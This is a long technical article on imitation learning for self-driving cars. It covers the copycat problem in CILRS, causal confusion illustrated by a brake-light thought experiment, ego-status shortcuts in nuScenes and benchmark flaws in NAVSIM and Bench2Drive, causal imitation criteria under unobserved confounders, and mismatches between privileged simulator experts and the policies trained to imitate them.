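Removing the speed input isn't an easy solution, because the policy needs to know the car's speed to decide how hard to brake, and a single image does not show it. Earlier images could supply the speed, but they also reveal the expert's previous actions. Researchers had repeatedly found that policies given earlier images predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse.

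### Same data, different driver

Codevilla and colleagues also trained CILRS repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the order of the examples. One resulting policy often ran into other vehicles, while another crashed less but tended to stop when there was no danger.

"Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving" reports that the success rate in dense traffic could change by up to 42% across 12 training runs. ImageNet pre-training reduced this variation only to 38% in dense traffic, but from 23% to 4% on empty streets. Apparently, several different policies can fit the recordings about equally well, and which one training finds depends on chance. Comparing two methods using one training run each is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

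### Three ways to discourage copying

The speed prediction in CILRS was the first of these repairs. The network has to estimate the car's current speed from the image alone, so its description of the image must include clues such as a clear road, a bend or a red light. The policy can then use these clues instead of the speed input. On empty streets in the new town and weather, this raised success from 66% to about 90%. In dense traffic, success rose from 13% to about 24%, but in regular traffic it hardly changed. The network can still rely on the speed input, and the version that ran out of time in 42% of drives had this repair.

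In 2020, Wen and colleagues tried to remove the information that makes copying possible. One network, the encoder, summarises the recent observations, and a second chooses an action from that summary. A third network, the adversary, predicts the expert's *previous* action from the same summary. They trained the encoder to improve the second network's choices and to make the adversary's predictions worse.

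The previous action and the next one are usually the same, so an encoder that removed all information about the previous action would also remove much of what predicts the next one. To avoid this, the adversary also receives the expert's current action. While the car waits at a red light, the current action is enough to predict the previous one, so the encoder does not need to remove anything. When the light turns green, the current action is "accelerate" and the previous one was "brake". The adversary can then identify the previous action only if the summary still contains it, so the encoder learns to remove it.

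Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots, not on cars. For a one-legged hopping robot, a version with the adversary alone had more than ten times the error of ordinary behaviour cloning when predicting the expert's next action, yet it earned more than twice the reward (683 compared with 293). The full method, which also limits how much information the summary can carry, earned 1,086, and the expert earned 1,780. The researchers reported no significant improvement yet with image inputs.

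Their 2021 method is simpler. They first train a small network to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone. Where this network makes a large error, the expert probably reacted to something new. They then train the driving policy on all the frames, giving more weight to those where the error was large. In the red-light example, giving the frame with the change a weight of 20 would raise the loss from copying from 1 to 20. The policy that uses the light would still have a loss of 12, provided that it reads that frame correctly, so training would now favor it.

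Wen and colleagues compared these methods in NoCrash's dense traffic. All the policies in the table also predicted speed, as CILRS does, and the policies that used earlier images received six of them. The method of randomly hiding past observations comes from ChauffeurNet, a Waymo planner.

| Training method | Success with speed input | Success without speed input |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
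| Earlier images as well | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Earlier images, randomly hidden | 34.0% | 25.3% |
| Earlier images, adversary | 35.7% | 27.4% |
| Earlier images, DAgger | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| Earlier images, extra weight on changes | 43.4% | 36.8% |

Extra weight was the best fix for policies that saw earlier images, beating even DAgger, which had the expert label 120,000 new situations. But when the policy was given the car's speed, extra weight only brought it back to the level of a policy that saw a single image. Extra weight had a clear advantage when the researchers withheld the speed and the policy had to infer it from the images.

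The copycat problem explains only some of CILRS's failures. In dense traffic in its training town, even the best policy, CILRS trained on 10 hours of data, crashed in 56% of drives and ran out of time in about 1%.

If the extra weight is too large, the policy learns too little from ordinary frames and sometimes can't stay in its lane. Errors in the recorded actions look like sudden reactions, so they receive extra weight too. The method also adds no new examples of the rarest scenarios.

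Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) tried to identify the causes of the expert's actions directly. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, they compressed each view of the scene into 128 variables and kept only the two whose past values helped to predict the car's future speed. In CARLA, the resulting policy reduced inertia failures by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30% compared with earlier methods. Despite its name, the method selects variables by association. A variable can predict the car's speed without causing it, and the researchers had to assume that they had observed every relevant influence. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, later designed a network to avoid copying and reported better results than existing fixes, also in CARLA.

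### A model that hardly needed to see

A car that never restarts is easy to spot in a closed-loop test. Open-loop evaluation can hide the same shortcut, because the recorded car always sets off on time and the model receives that car's true speed at every moment.

Many researchers compared end-to-end models on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues found that the car was going more or less straight in 73.9% of the data. They trained a small network, Ego-MLP, using only a route command and the car's *ego status* (its velocity, acceleration and yaw angle), without camera images.

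Ego-MLP's average path error was 0.35 metres. VAD and UniAD, two much larger models that also used cameras, had errors of 0.37 and 0.46 metres when they received the same ego status, and 1.25 and 1.03 metres when they did not. Ego-MLP's collision rate was also about the same as theirs. Continuing straight ahead at the current speed gave an error of 0.83 metres.

Li and colleagues then replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones. The model could no longer detect any objects, but its path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they instead set the speed reading to zero, the error rose to 6.16 metres. The blank-image test is the stronger evidence that VAD's planned path depends little on what the cameras show. A false speed reading would cause errors in any planner that uses one, because a car's position in three seconds depends heavily on its current speed.

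A new measure, the share of predicted paths that hit the edge of the road, separated the models better. It was 2.93% for Ego-MLP, 2.47% for VAD and 1.59% for UniAD. But this measure also rewarded staying still. VAD's score improved to 1.23% when it treated the car as stationary, because a car that does not move rarely hits the edge of the road.

Some researchers have since changed the models. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a model with two branches. One branch plans from a representation of the scene that excludes ego status, the other uses ego status, and a later stage combines their plans. This makes it harder for the model to rely on ego status as a shortcut, but most work on exposing the shortcut has gone into better tests.

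### Newer tests and their own shortcuts

*NAVSIM* (2024) simulates a model's proposed path for four seconds and scores it for safety, progress and comfort instead of closeness to the human path. It also excludes scenes that a car could handle by keeping a constant velocity. A network that sees only ego status scores 66.4 out of 100, while the best camera-based models score about 94. Bench2Drive goes further and has the model drive 220 routes in CARLA, each built around a difficult situation. AD-MLP, another model without cameras, had done well on nuScenes but completed none of the routes.

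Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, found that a model can still score well on NAVSIM without seeing the current traffic. They took a leading model and replaced its current camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same place. This gave it the road layout but no current information about cars, pedestrians or traffic lights. It scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with its cameras. Löwens and colleagues explain that the car's initial motion often shows that the human driver had already begun to brake, and that stored information about a crossing ahead is then enough for the model to continue braking. NAVSIM also tests only four seconds of driving at a time, which leaves little time for anything else to happen.

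On Bench2Drive, the model completed 9.5% of routes from memory and 30.5% with cameras. These routes last much longer and start with the car stationary, so its initial motion provides no information.

Closed-loop tests can also mislead. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's standard controller often replaced a model's steering with its own, aimed at the next point on the route. On ten routes, UniAD's driving score was 53.4, while a blind car that followed the route at a constant 5 metres per second scored 48.6. Without this replacement, UniAD's score fell to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. *LaWanle* (2026) excludes CARLA benchmarks, arguing that their artificial images and small number of scripted scenes let policies overfit to the simulator. It points instead to closed-loop tests in scenes reconstructed from real drives.

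Bench2Drive's comfort score favoured cars that got stuck. It divided each drive into one-second segments and checked each for harsh movements, so segments in which the car stood still counted as comfortable. Across eight models, the correlation between the comfort score and time spent standing still was 0.97. VAD had the best comfort score and stood still for 48% of the time. Some of that waiting may have been correct, since the driver with the highest driving score, a rule-based one with full information about the simulation, stood still for 20% of the time. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues propose measuring comfort over the distance driven, so that standing still doesn't raise the score.

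## The brake-light experiment: confusing an effect with a cause

CILRS relied on its own speed, which was partly a result of its earlier braking. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the wider problem and proposes a way to identify which inputs an expert responds to. It begins with a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. The first network's images show the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second network gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both match the driver closely on the recordings, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although braking turns the light on.

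### A light that predicts braking almost perfectly

Suppose a recording has 10,000 frames, taken at ten per second, and the driver stops for a pedestrian 20 times, for five seconds each time. The brake light in each frame shows what the driver did a tenth of a second earlier, so it is still off in the first frame of each stop and still on in the first frame after the stop.

| Pedestrian ahead | Brake light | Frames | Expert | Policy that follows the light |
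|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | 8,980 | Drives on | Drives on |
| Yes | On | 980 | Brakes | Brakes |
| Yes | Off | 20 | Brakes | Drives on |
| No | On | 20 | Drives on | Brakes |

The policy that brakes only when the brake light is on matches the expert in 9,960 frames, or 99.6%. A policy that responds to pedestrians but gets 1% of frames wrong matches in only 99%, so training favours the first policy. When that policy drives, the light is off at the start, so the policy does not brake and the light stays off. It does not stop for any of the 20 pedestrians.

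In the recording, the expert brakes in 98% of frames with the light on and 0.2% of frames with it off. If an engineer controlled the light with a switch, p(brake | do(light on)) and p(brake | do(light off)) would both be 10%, the share of frames with a pedestrian.

Someone who knows that pedestrians are the confounder can calculate this figure without touching the switch. When the light is on, the expert brakes in every frame with a pedestrian and in none without one. Weighting these two braking rates by how often pedestrians are present or absent in the whole recording gives 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.1. Statisticians call this calculation *backdoor adjustment*. It requires knowing what to adjust for, and a network trained on raw images isn't given that information.

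### Why extra inputs can hurt and extra recordings may not help

Covering the dashboard removes information, but it also removes the shortcut, so the second network has to learn about pedestrians. De Haan and colleagues point to a similar result from Dequan Wang and others, who tested driving policies in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far. It also had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 on average, against 3.4), though the counts varied a lot.

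In their own experiments, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs of five simple tasks. Two were MountainCar, in which a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, and Hopper, which has a one-legged robot. The other three were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies given this extra input either needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that saw the number had a lower error on held-out recordings but scored fewer points.

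More recordings of the same kind would not change the proportions in the table. With 100,000 frames, 400 would contradict the light instead of 40, and following it would still be right 99.6% of the time. Extra data would help only if it reduced the other policy's errors in judging pedestrians to fewer than 0.4% of frames. If the light had no delay, no frame would contradict it, and even unlimited recordings could not distinguish the two explanations.

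Statistical methods for discovering causes have a related problem. In an example from Kaddour and colleagues, a graph in which slippery pavements cause rain can fit the observations as well as one in which rain causes slippery pavements. A standard test checks whether an input still helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, where the true causes are the car's position and speed. These two inputs carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's action, and the irrelevant previous action carried 0.65. Once the previous state and action were known, all three carried less than 0.03 bits, and the irrelevant one carried the most. The test fails because the car's new position and speed follow exactly from the old ones and so add no information, and more data would only make those near-zero values more precise.

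### Training every candidate, then testing them

De Haan and colleagues therefore use interventions. Their method trains policies for all possible sets of causes, then looks for the best one.

They write a candidate graph G as a list of ones and zeros, one for each input, where a one means that the expert responds to that input. A single network represents all the candidates:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

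The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each input by its own one or zero, which hides the inputs assumed to be irrelevant. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish a light that is off from one that is hidden. During training, the program draws a new G at random for each example, and the network learns to predict the expert's action as well as it can from the remaining inputs. The brake-light example has two inputs, so there are four candidates for G: pedestrian and light, pedestrian only, light only, and neither.

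The second stage can work in either of two ways. In *policy execution*, the program picks a graph, lets the matching policy act for a whole episode and records the total reward. It then fits a weight to each input by linear regression, tries graphs with high-weight inputs more often, and repeats. Suppose the four brake-light policies earn these rewards:

- pedestrian only: 10
- pedestrian and light: 2
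- light only: 0
- neither: 0

The average is 6 for policies that use the pedestrian and 0 for the others, so the pedestrian's weight is +6. The average is 1 for policies that use the light and 5 for the others, so the light's weight is −4. The program keeps the pedestrian and drops the light.

In *expert query*, the program runs the mixture of policies to collect situations, picks the ones where the candidates disagree most, and asks the expert what to do in them. One such situation is a pedestrian ahead while the brake light is off. Unlike DAgger's labels, the expert's answers are needed only to determine which candidate is right.

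On MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes and identified the correct causes. GAIL, which trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. Expert queries recovered only part of the lost performance, but used far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. Randomly hiding inputs during training without then searching for the right graph helped less.

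The Atari games required another step, because a single pixel is not a meaningful cause. A type of variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images, first reduced each frame to 30 or 50 numbers, each ideally representing one feature of the scene. In Pong and UpNDown, policy execution then performed as well as a policy trained on compressed images without the added number. Expert queries did not work on these games.

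With n inputs there are 2ⁿ graphs, or about a billion for 30 inputs and a million billion for 50. Because the weights are linear, the program doesn't have to test every graph, but the network still has to represent them all. With 30 inputs, a training run that drew a million different graphs would cover less than a thousandth of them. The method also needs inputs that separate causes from nuisances. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's inputs with a fixed rotation, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

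De Haan and colleagues did not test the method on driving. Policy execution would be hard to use on a road, because a policy that ignores pedestrians would have to drive before it could get a bad score. Policy execution also needs a reward, which plain imitation does not.

### Is the problem causal at all?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) attributes the failures in de Haan's experiments to limited data or an inadequate network, rather than to confusion between cause and effect. It argues that feedback makes the failures worse, since each wrong action changes the next input. The learner in these experiments can observe every relevant variable, including the previous action, so behaviour cloning would learn the right policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a network flexible enough to represent the expert. When Spencer and colleagues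 repeated the experiments with better optimisation and different networks, behaviour cloning gave reasonable results.

The table supports both accounts. It includes all four combinations of pedestrian and light, so a learner that never misjudged a pedestrian would reach 100% and rely on the pedestrian rather than the light, but a learner that makes mistakes has a reason to choose the light. In practice, the two accounts differ in their remedies. Spencer and colleagues propose running the policy in a simulator and giving more weight to recorded situations that the policy meets more often than the expert did.

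In the brake-light example, the policy that follows the light never brakes. If pedestrians still appear in 10% of frames, driving with this policy produces 1,000 frames out of 10,000 with a pedestrian present and the light off, compared with 20 in the recording. Each of those 20 recorded frames therefore gets a weight of 50. Frames with the light on get a weight of zero, because this policy never produces them. Following the light is now wrong in 10% of the weighted data, so training shifts the policy toward braking for the pedestrian instead. This doesn't require anyone to identify a cause or ask the expert anything new.

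This works only if the expert visited every situation the policy gets into. Where the expert did not, there is no data to reweight, and Spencer and colleagues accept that the learner must query the expert again. They also accept that a cause the learner cannot observe would be a true confounder. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats such hidden causes as a separate problem from causal confusion.

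### Replacing the search over graphs

Later methods try to base the policy on the right causes without testing candidates one by one. The Causal Imitative Model of Samsami and colleagues, for example, keeps only two of its 128 variables. Changing these two and reconstructing the image showed that one mostly affects the positions of the cars in front and behind, and the other the number of cars in front. In the CARLA town where it trained, the model crashed or got stuck in 20% of drives, compared with 65% for the imitation planner it builds on. In a second town, the rates were 38% and 74%.

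Little of that gain came from selecting causes. A version that used all 128 variables failed in 22% and 42% of drives. Selection mattered more when the researchers adapted both versions to a third town using only 100 examples, where the failure rates were 29% with selection and 38% without. The model also receives no information about traffic lights. Samsami and colleagues considered this harmless because in busy towns another car is usually waiting at the light. The car in front then serves as a stand-in for the signal, so the policy would have no reason to stop if it reached a red light first.

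*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) introduces OREO, a method that avoids choosing causes. OREO trains a network to describe each patch of an image with one of 512 codes, and patches that show similar things tend to get the same code. While the policy trains, OREO hides each code half the time, along with every patch that has it. Hiding a whole brake light forces the policy to learn from other objects too. If OREO hid scattered units instead, enough of the light would stay visible for the policy to use.

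On 27 Atari games with the previous action on screen, OREO's average score was 105.6% of a human player's, compared with 73.2% for behaviour cloning. The medians were much closer, at 51.2% and 44.1%, so a few games account for much of the gain. De Haan's method scored 71.7% on average without its intervention stage, and Park and colleagues report that adding that stage improved the score only slightly. In CARLA, with 150 demonstrations, OREO raised the success rate from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn and from 18% to 30% on longer routes with moving obstacles. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not identify causes. It spreads the policy's attention over all objects, including irrelevant ones.

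Where an expert looks may show which objects matter. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while they drove in CARLA or played Atari games. They combined the gaze points from just before, during and just after each frame into a map that is bright where the person was looking. An extra term in the training loss penalises differences between this map and the parts of the image where the network is most active. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian looks at the pedestrian, so the loss penalises the network for being more active at the dashboard light than at the pedestrian. The policy doesn't need an eye tracker after training.

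Banayeeanzade and colleagues collected 71 minutes of driving on ten Bench2Drive tasks, chosen because causal confusion seemed especially likely there. GABRIL improved on behaviour cloning's driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. However, they trained only one model per method, and Codevilla and colleagues had found much larger differences between training runs of the same method. Gaze is also an imperfect guide, because drivers glance at things that don't affect their driving and notice other things without looking directly at them. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that GABRIL is not designed for the copycat problem.

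### Changing what the policy copies

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, look for the source of confusion in the expert's path. A driver may wander slightly off the middle of the lane through habit or imprecise steering, and a network that has to reproduce this will look for an explanation somewhere in the scene. Their method gives the planner three other training signals, all based on what the car's own perception network detects:

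- The planner has to choose the correct lane, which is the one closest to where the expert's path ended.
- Where a point on the expert's path is close to the centre of that lane, the centre replaces it as the target.
- The planner receives a penalty if its path would overlap with the predicted position of another road user.

On Bench2Drive, the resulting model completed 48.64% of routes, compared with 15% for VAD, which has a similar design. Huang and colleagues also added the signals one at a time and measured success on merging and overtaking.

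| Training signals | Merging | Overtaking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.46% | 13.33% | 14.89% |
| With lane centres | 24.44% | 26.25% | 25.35% |
| With lane centres and lane choice | 23.75% | 44.44% | 34.10% |
| With all three signals | 35.00% | 73.33% | 54.17% |
| All three signals, no imitation loss | 31.25% | 35.56% | 33.40% |

The last version had an average path error of 2.89 metres, more than three times that of the version trained only by imitation, but succeeded more than twice as often. Huang and colleagues credit better causal reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the new signals directly train the planner to stay in a lane and avoid collisions, while with imitation alone it has to infer these goals. No experiment in the paper changes a supposed cause to see whether the policy responds. The method also depends on accurate perception, because a lane or vehicle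 that the network fails to detect can't provide a signal.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, return to backdoor adjustment. They sort a trained model's internal descriptions of objects, lanes and traffic into a small set of typical contexts, then train a new model to subtract whatever it could have predicted from the context alone. In their tests, CausalVAD completed 19.42% of Bench2Drive routes, compared with 14.18% for the compact version of VAD. Setting the speed input to zero raised CausalVAD's path error from 0.54 to 4.80 metres and the compact VAD's from 0.74 to 6.94. Both errors grew about ninefold, so CausalVAD seems to rely on the speed input nearly as much as the compact VAD does. The adjustment also depends on the quality of the contexts, which come from a model that may itself have learned misleading correlations.

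*CausalDrive* (2026) separates the expert's path into an intended route and a personal driving style, an idea close to that of Huang and colleagues. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes shortcut learning as an open challenge and finds that methods for separating causal factors struggle with complex scenes.

### New combinations and new causes

Finding the right causes should help when a rare scenario combines familiar things in an unfamiliar way. Tang and colleagues describe recordings in which other cars brake mostly at junctions. A policy may learn to slow down at junctions and then react too late to a car that brakes somewhere else. A policy that responds to the braking car would react in time in both places, even if no car in the recordings braked away from a junction. GABRIL's results fit this, since its gain was as large in new combinations of weather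 and lighting as on familiar routes.

However, a policy that has learned each cause separately may still fail when two occur together. Suppose it has learned to move left around a cyclist and to keep right for an oncoming lorry. If it meets both on a narrow road, it should slow down and wait, which it did not learn from either situation.

The fallen ladder is a harder case. Suppose an engineer gives de Haan's method an extra input that is 1 when there is a ladder on the road and 0 otherwise. If no recording contains a ladder, the input is always 0, and a graph that includes it predicts the expert's actions as well as one that doesn't. Test drives without ladders can't show which graph is right either. Even if the engineer declared the ladder a cause, the network's weights for that input would still have their random starting values, so the policy would respond arbitrarily to a ladder.

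OREO would represent a falling ladder with codes learned from other objects, perhaps those for lane markings. GABRIL has no record of a driver looking at one, although a few recorded encounters might be enough to show that the ladder mattered. Spencer and colleagues' reweighting would not help either, because the policy is no more likely than the expert to come across a falling ladder.

Huang and colleagues' collision penalty comes closest to covering such a case, because it applies to any moving object the perception network detects and does not need a recording of how an expert avoided it. A planner trained with this penalty might steer around a ladder if the perception network recognises it as an obstacle.

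## The unseen tail light: when demonstrations cannot be enough

In the brake-light example, the pedestrian was visible in the images, and the network only had to learn to use that information. But a recording can also leave out what the driver reacted to. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning With Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of drones that film highway traffic from above. The footage shows each car's position and speed but not the tail lights, which drivers watch to decide when to brake, so a policy can copy everything in the footage perfectly and still drive badly.

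### A light that is on half the time

The smallest version of the problem has one light and one decision. The tail light of the car in front is on half the time. The expert brakes exactly when it is on, and success means matching the light, so the expert always succeeds. The footage shows only that the expert brakes in half of all cases. A policy that reproduces this frequency brakes at random, and its success rate is

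0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

No other policy would do better, because one that brakes with probability q succeeds with probability 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is always 0.5. The first product covers cases where the light is on and the policy brakes, and the second covers cases where the light is off and the policy drives on. More footage would not help either, because it would be the same whether the light was on or off. *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an abstract example with the same result.

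When the hidden cause is rare, the average success rate looks much better. If the tail light is on in one case in a thousand, a policy that copies the expert's braking frequency succeeds 99.8% of the time, but it brakes in only one in a thousand of the cases where it should.

Now suppose the footage also shows whether the car in front is slowing down, and that this agrees with the light 90% of the time, whether the light is on or off. In the original example, with the light on half the time, the expert brakes in 90% of the cases where the car is slowing and in 10% of the others. A policy that copies these frequencies succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A policy that always brakes when the car is slowing, and never otherwise, succeeds 90% of the time. Reaching 100% would require a clue that always agrees with the light. Even then, a real car starts to slow just after its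 light comes on, so the policy would brake later than the expert.

Several inputs together can sometimes fully replace a missing one. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) describes a driver who reacts to car horns, which a car without microphones can't detect. In this example, the traffic in front, behind and to the side fully determines whether a horn sounds. A policy with all three views can infer when the driver would have heard a horn, and it matches the expert exactly. Without the side camera, its success rate is 50%, however it uses the other two views.

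### What makes behaviour imitable

Zhang and colleagues use a causal diagram to work out when copying is sure to work. In the diagram, an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. Let X be the expert's action, Y the result (how well the drive goes, which nobody records) and L the tail light. An arrow runs from X to Y. Arrows also run from L to X, because the driver reacts to the light, and from L to Y, because braking is right only when the light is on.

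The expert's performance is *imitable*, given a diagram, if the recordings determine a policy π for which

P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every world that fits the diagram. The right-hand side is the distribution of results when the expert drives, and the left-hand side is the distribution when the policy does. Many different worlds can fit the same diagram and produce the same recordings, so the policy has to work in all of them.

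Zhang and colleagues proved that this is possible if and only if the policy's inputs include some set Z for which

Y ⊥ X | Z, in the diagram without the arrows that leave X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Deleting the arrows that leave X removes the action's effects. Any remaining connection between the action and the result must come from elsewhere, such as a shared cause, and knowing Z must remove it. If it does, ordinary behaviour cloning with Z as its input, π(x | z) = P(x | z), matches the expert's results.

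The tail light fails this test because it affects both the action and the result, and no recorded input breaks that connection. A hidden influence on the driver is harmless if it affects the result only through the driver's actions. For example, if a driver's mood affects the result only through speed, a policy that reproduces the same mixture of speeds will get the same mixture of results.

A policy also passes the test if its inputs include everything the expert responded to and no hidden factor influences both the action and another variable in the diagram. This is the usual justification for behaviour cloning, although it assumes enough data to learn the expert's behaviour exactly.

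"Not imitable" means that no policy can guarantee the expert's results in every world that fits the diagram. A policy may still do reasonably well in the real world. The slowing car in the example above doesn't pass the test, yet it raised the success rate from 50% to 82%.

The frequencies in the recordings sometimes make imitation possible in a case that the diagram alone rules out. Suppose the action affects the result only through the gap to the car in front, and we can calculate from the recordings how each action changes that gap. A policy that produces the same distribution of gaps as the expert will then produce the same distribution of results. Zhang and colleagues generated 100,000 random models with a diagram of this type and yes-or-no variables, and the expert could be imitated this way in about half of them.

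### An extra input that made imitation worse

The criterion can also identify inputs that a policy should ignore. Zhang and colleagues tested this with highD, a set of drone recordings of cars on German highways. Their policy set its car's speed. It had access to the speed of the car in front and whether a car on its left was braking, but not to the tail light or the weather. Both hidden factors affected the car on the left, and the weather also affected the result. The light affected the result only through the driver's action, so the speed of the car in front was enough to satisfy the criterion.

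A policy that used only this speed produced almost the same distribution of results as the expert. The distance between the two distributions was 0.0018, where zero means they are identical. When the policy also used the braking of the car on the left, the distance rose to 0.2937. Both policies reproduced the expert's speeds well, so comparing the policies with the recordings would not have exposed the difference.

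A simpler version with yes-or-no variables shows what went wrong. The light is on 62% of the time and, independently, the weather is bad 62% of the time. The expert brakes when the light is on, and the car on the left brakes only when the light is on and the weather is bad. Under an artificial rule, braking succeeds only in good weather and not braking only in bad weather. The expert succeeds 47.2% of the time, as does a policy that brakes at random 62% of the time.

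A policy that also watches the car on the left succeeds only 29.2% of the time. When that car brakes, the expert always brakes too and always fails, and the policy copies this. When that car does not brake, the expert brakes only in good weather, so its braking always succeeds. The policy sees neither the tail light nor the weather, so in these cases it brakes at random and misses many of the expert's successes.

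The experiment shows that an extra input can do harm, but not how often this happens on real roads. Only the two cars' speeds came from the drone recordings. Zhang and colleagues constructed everything else, and used an automated search to choose relationships between the variables that would make the extra input as harmful as possible.

### When a later decision repairs an earlier one

Kumor and colleagues extended the criterion to cover the many decisions in a drive. Suppose a driver hears on the radio that the left lane is closed ahead and moves to the right. The policy can't hear the radio, so it picks a lane at random. Nearer the closure, a sign shows which lane is open, and there is still time to change. If the result depends only on the lane the car is in when it reaches the closure, the expert's performance is imitable, even though the first decision on its own is not.

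The policy must base its second decision on the sign and ignore the lane it is already in. In the recordings, the current lane is as good a guide as the sign, because the driver chose it after hearing the radio. When the policy drives, it has only guessed which lane to take. A policy that stays in its lane because the expert did would repeat the copycat problem.

The extended criterion works backwards from the last decision. With the policy making all later decisions, each action must either pass the earlier test or have no effect on the result. Kumor and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds suitable inputs without trying every combination. If the sign stands beyond the last place to change lanes, the algorithm finds no solution, and they proved that none exists.

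They tested the method on four diagrams, with 10,000 random models for each. In a diagram where a later action could repair an earlier one, the average gap between the policy's results and the expert's was 0.04% with their method and 0.26% for a policy that used every available input. Ignoring the diagram worsened results only slightly in a typical random model. The method had a clearer advantage in a second experiment, which again used altered highD data and relationships designed to be difficult.

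### Who draws the diagram?

All of this depends on the right diagram, and nobody has a trusted one for camera images. Kumor and colleagues accept that the imitator must supply the causal structure, which they consider unavoidable when some variables are hidden. An engineer might be able to draw a diagram for a table of cars' speeds, but for a camera image, someone would first have to decide which objects and events count as variables. The diagram would also have to include causes outside the image, such as a horn or a driver's memory that children often cross at a certain corner.

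Learning the diagram from recordings does not yet solve this. The method of Samsami and colleagues, for example, assumes that the images contain every relevant cause, and the unseen tail light violates that assumption. Ruan and colleagues proved that if hidden factors can affect the expert's actions, the results and what happens next, no policy learned from demonstrations can guarantee the expert's performance. Their guarantees require further assumptions, for example that the hidden factors do not affect what happens next.

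*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applied the sequential criterion to simulated robots that act for a thousand steps or more. In one test, an ant-like robot had to cross a maze in a wind it could not sense. The expert knew which way the robot was facing, but the policy had only a compass that the wind disturbed. The expert reached the goal in 87.6% of runs. Behaviour cloning reached it in 77.9% of runs without the compass and in none with it.

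The wind had changed between training and testing. Before the change, three other imitation methods performed about as well with the compass as without it, so a test in the training conditions would not have revealed the problem. When the disturbance was only 15% as strong, one of these methods succeeded more often with the compass (80.5% of runs) than without it (76.6%).

Tagor and colleagues built these environments, so they knew from the start that the policy should ignore the compass. They warn that a wrong diagram can produce a biased policy and describe learning the diagram from data as an open problem.

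The criterion can be useful even without a complete diagram, because one hidden cause that affects both the action and the result is enough to rule out a guarantee. Engineers can then give the policy the missing information or record an expert who doesn't have it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes another option, in which the policy uses the history of the task to infer what the expert saw. But that history also makes it easier for a driving policy to copy the expert's last action.

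### An expert that sees through parked vans

All-knowing experts in simulators can make the mismatch worse. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) studied this in the CARLA simulator. They started with an expert called PDM-Lite, which knows the exact position and motion of every road user, including those hidden behind obstacles. TransFuser, the policy that imitates it, has only a camera and lidar, which measures distances with lasers.

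Nguyen and colleagues call the first mismatch *visibility asymmetry*. Suppose one parked van in 50 has a pedestrian behind it who is about to step out, and the expert brakes while the van still hides them. To the policy, this van looks like the other 49, so behaviour cloning teaches it to brake with a probability of 2% at every van. The policy most needs examples of how to react when someone suddenly appears in front of a moving car, but the recordings contain few of these because the expert has already slowed down by the time the pedestrian comes into view.

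The second mismatch is *uncertainty asymmetry*. An expert that has access to an oncoming car's exact speed can safely turn through a very small gap, but a policy that copies the turn may crash if its speed estimate is slightly off.

To reduce both mismatches, Nguyen and colleagues changed the expert, and called the new version LEAD:

- It ignores road users and traffic lights outside the policy's camera view, and takes darkness and bad weather into account when deciding what is visible.
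- It brakes for visible hazards nearby, even if the exact speeds do not predict a collision.
- It drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming vehicles when it turns across their path.

They then trained the same network on the same amount of driving from each expert. The table gives driving scores out of 100, which combine the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations. The policy's scores are averages over three training runs.

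| Benchmark | Policy trained on PDM-Lite | Policy trained on LEAD | PDM-Lite itself | LEAD itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest6 v2 (routes of about 2 km) | 22.5 | 34.1 | 73 | 73 |
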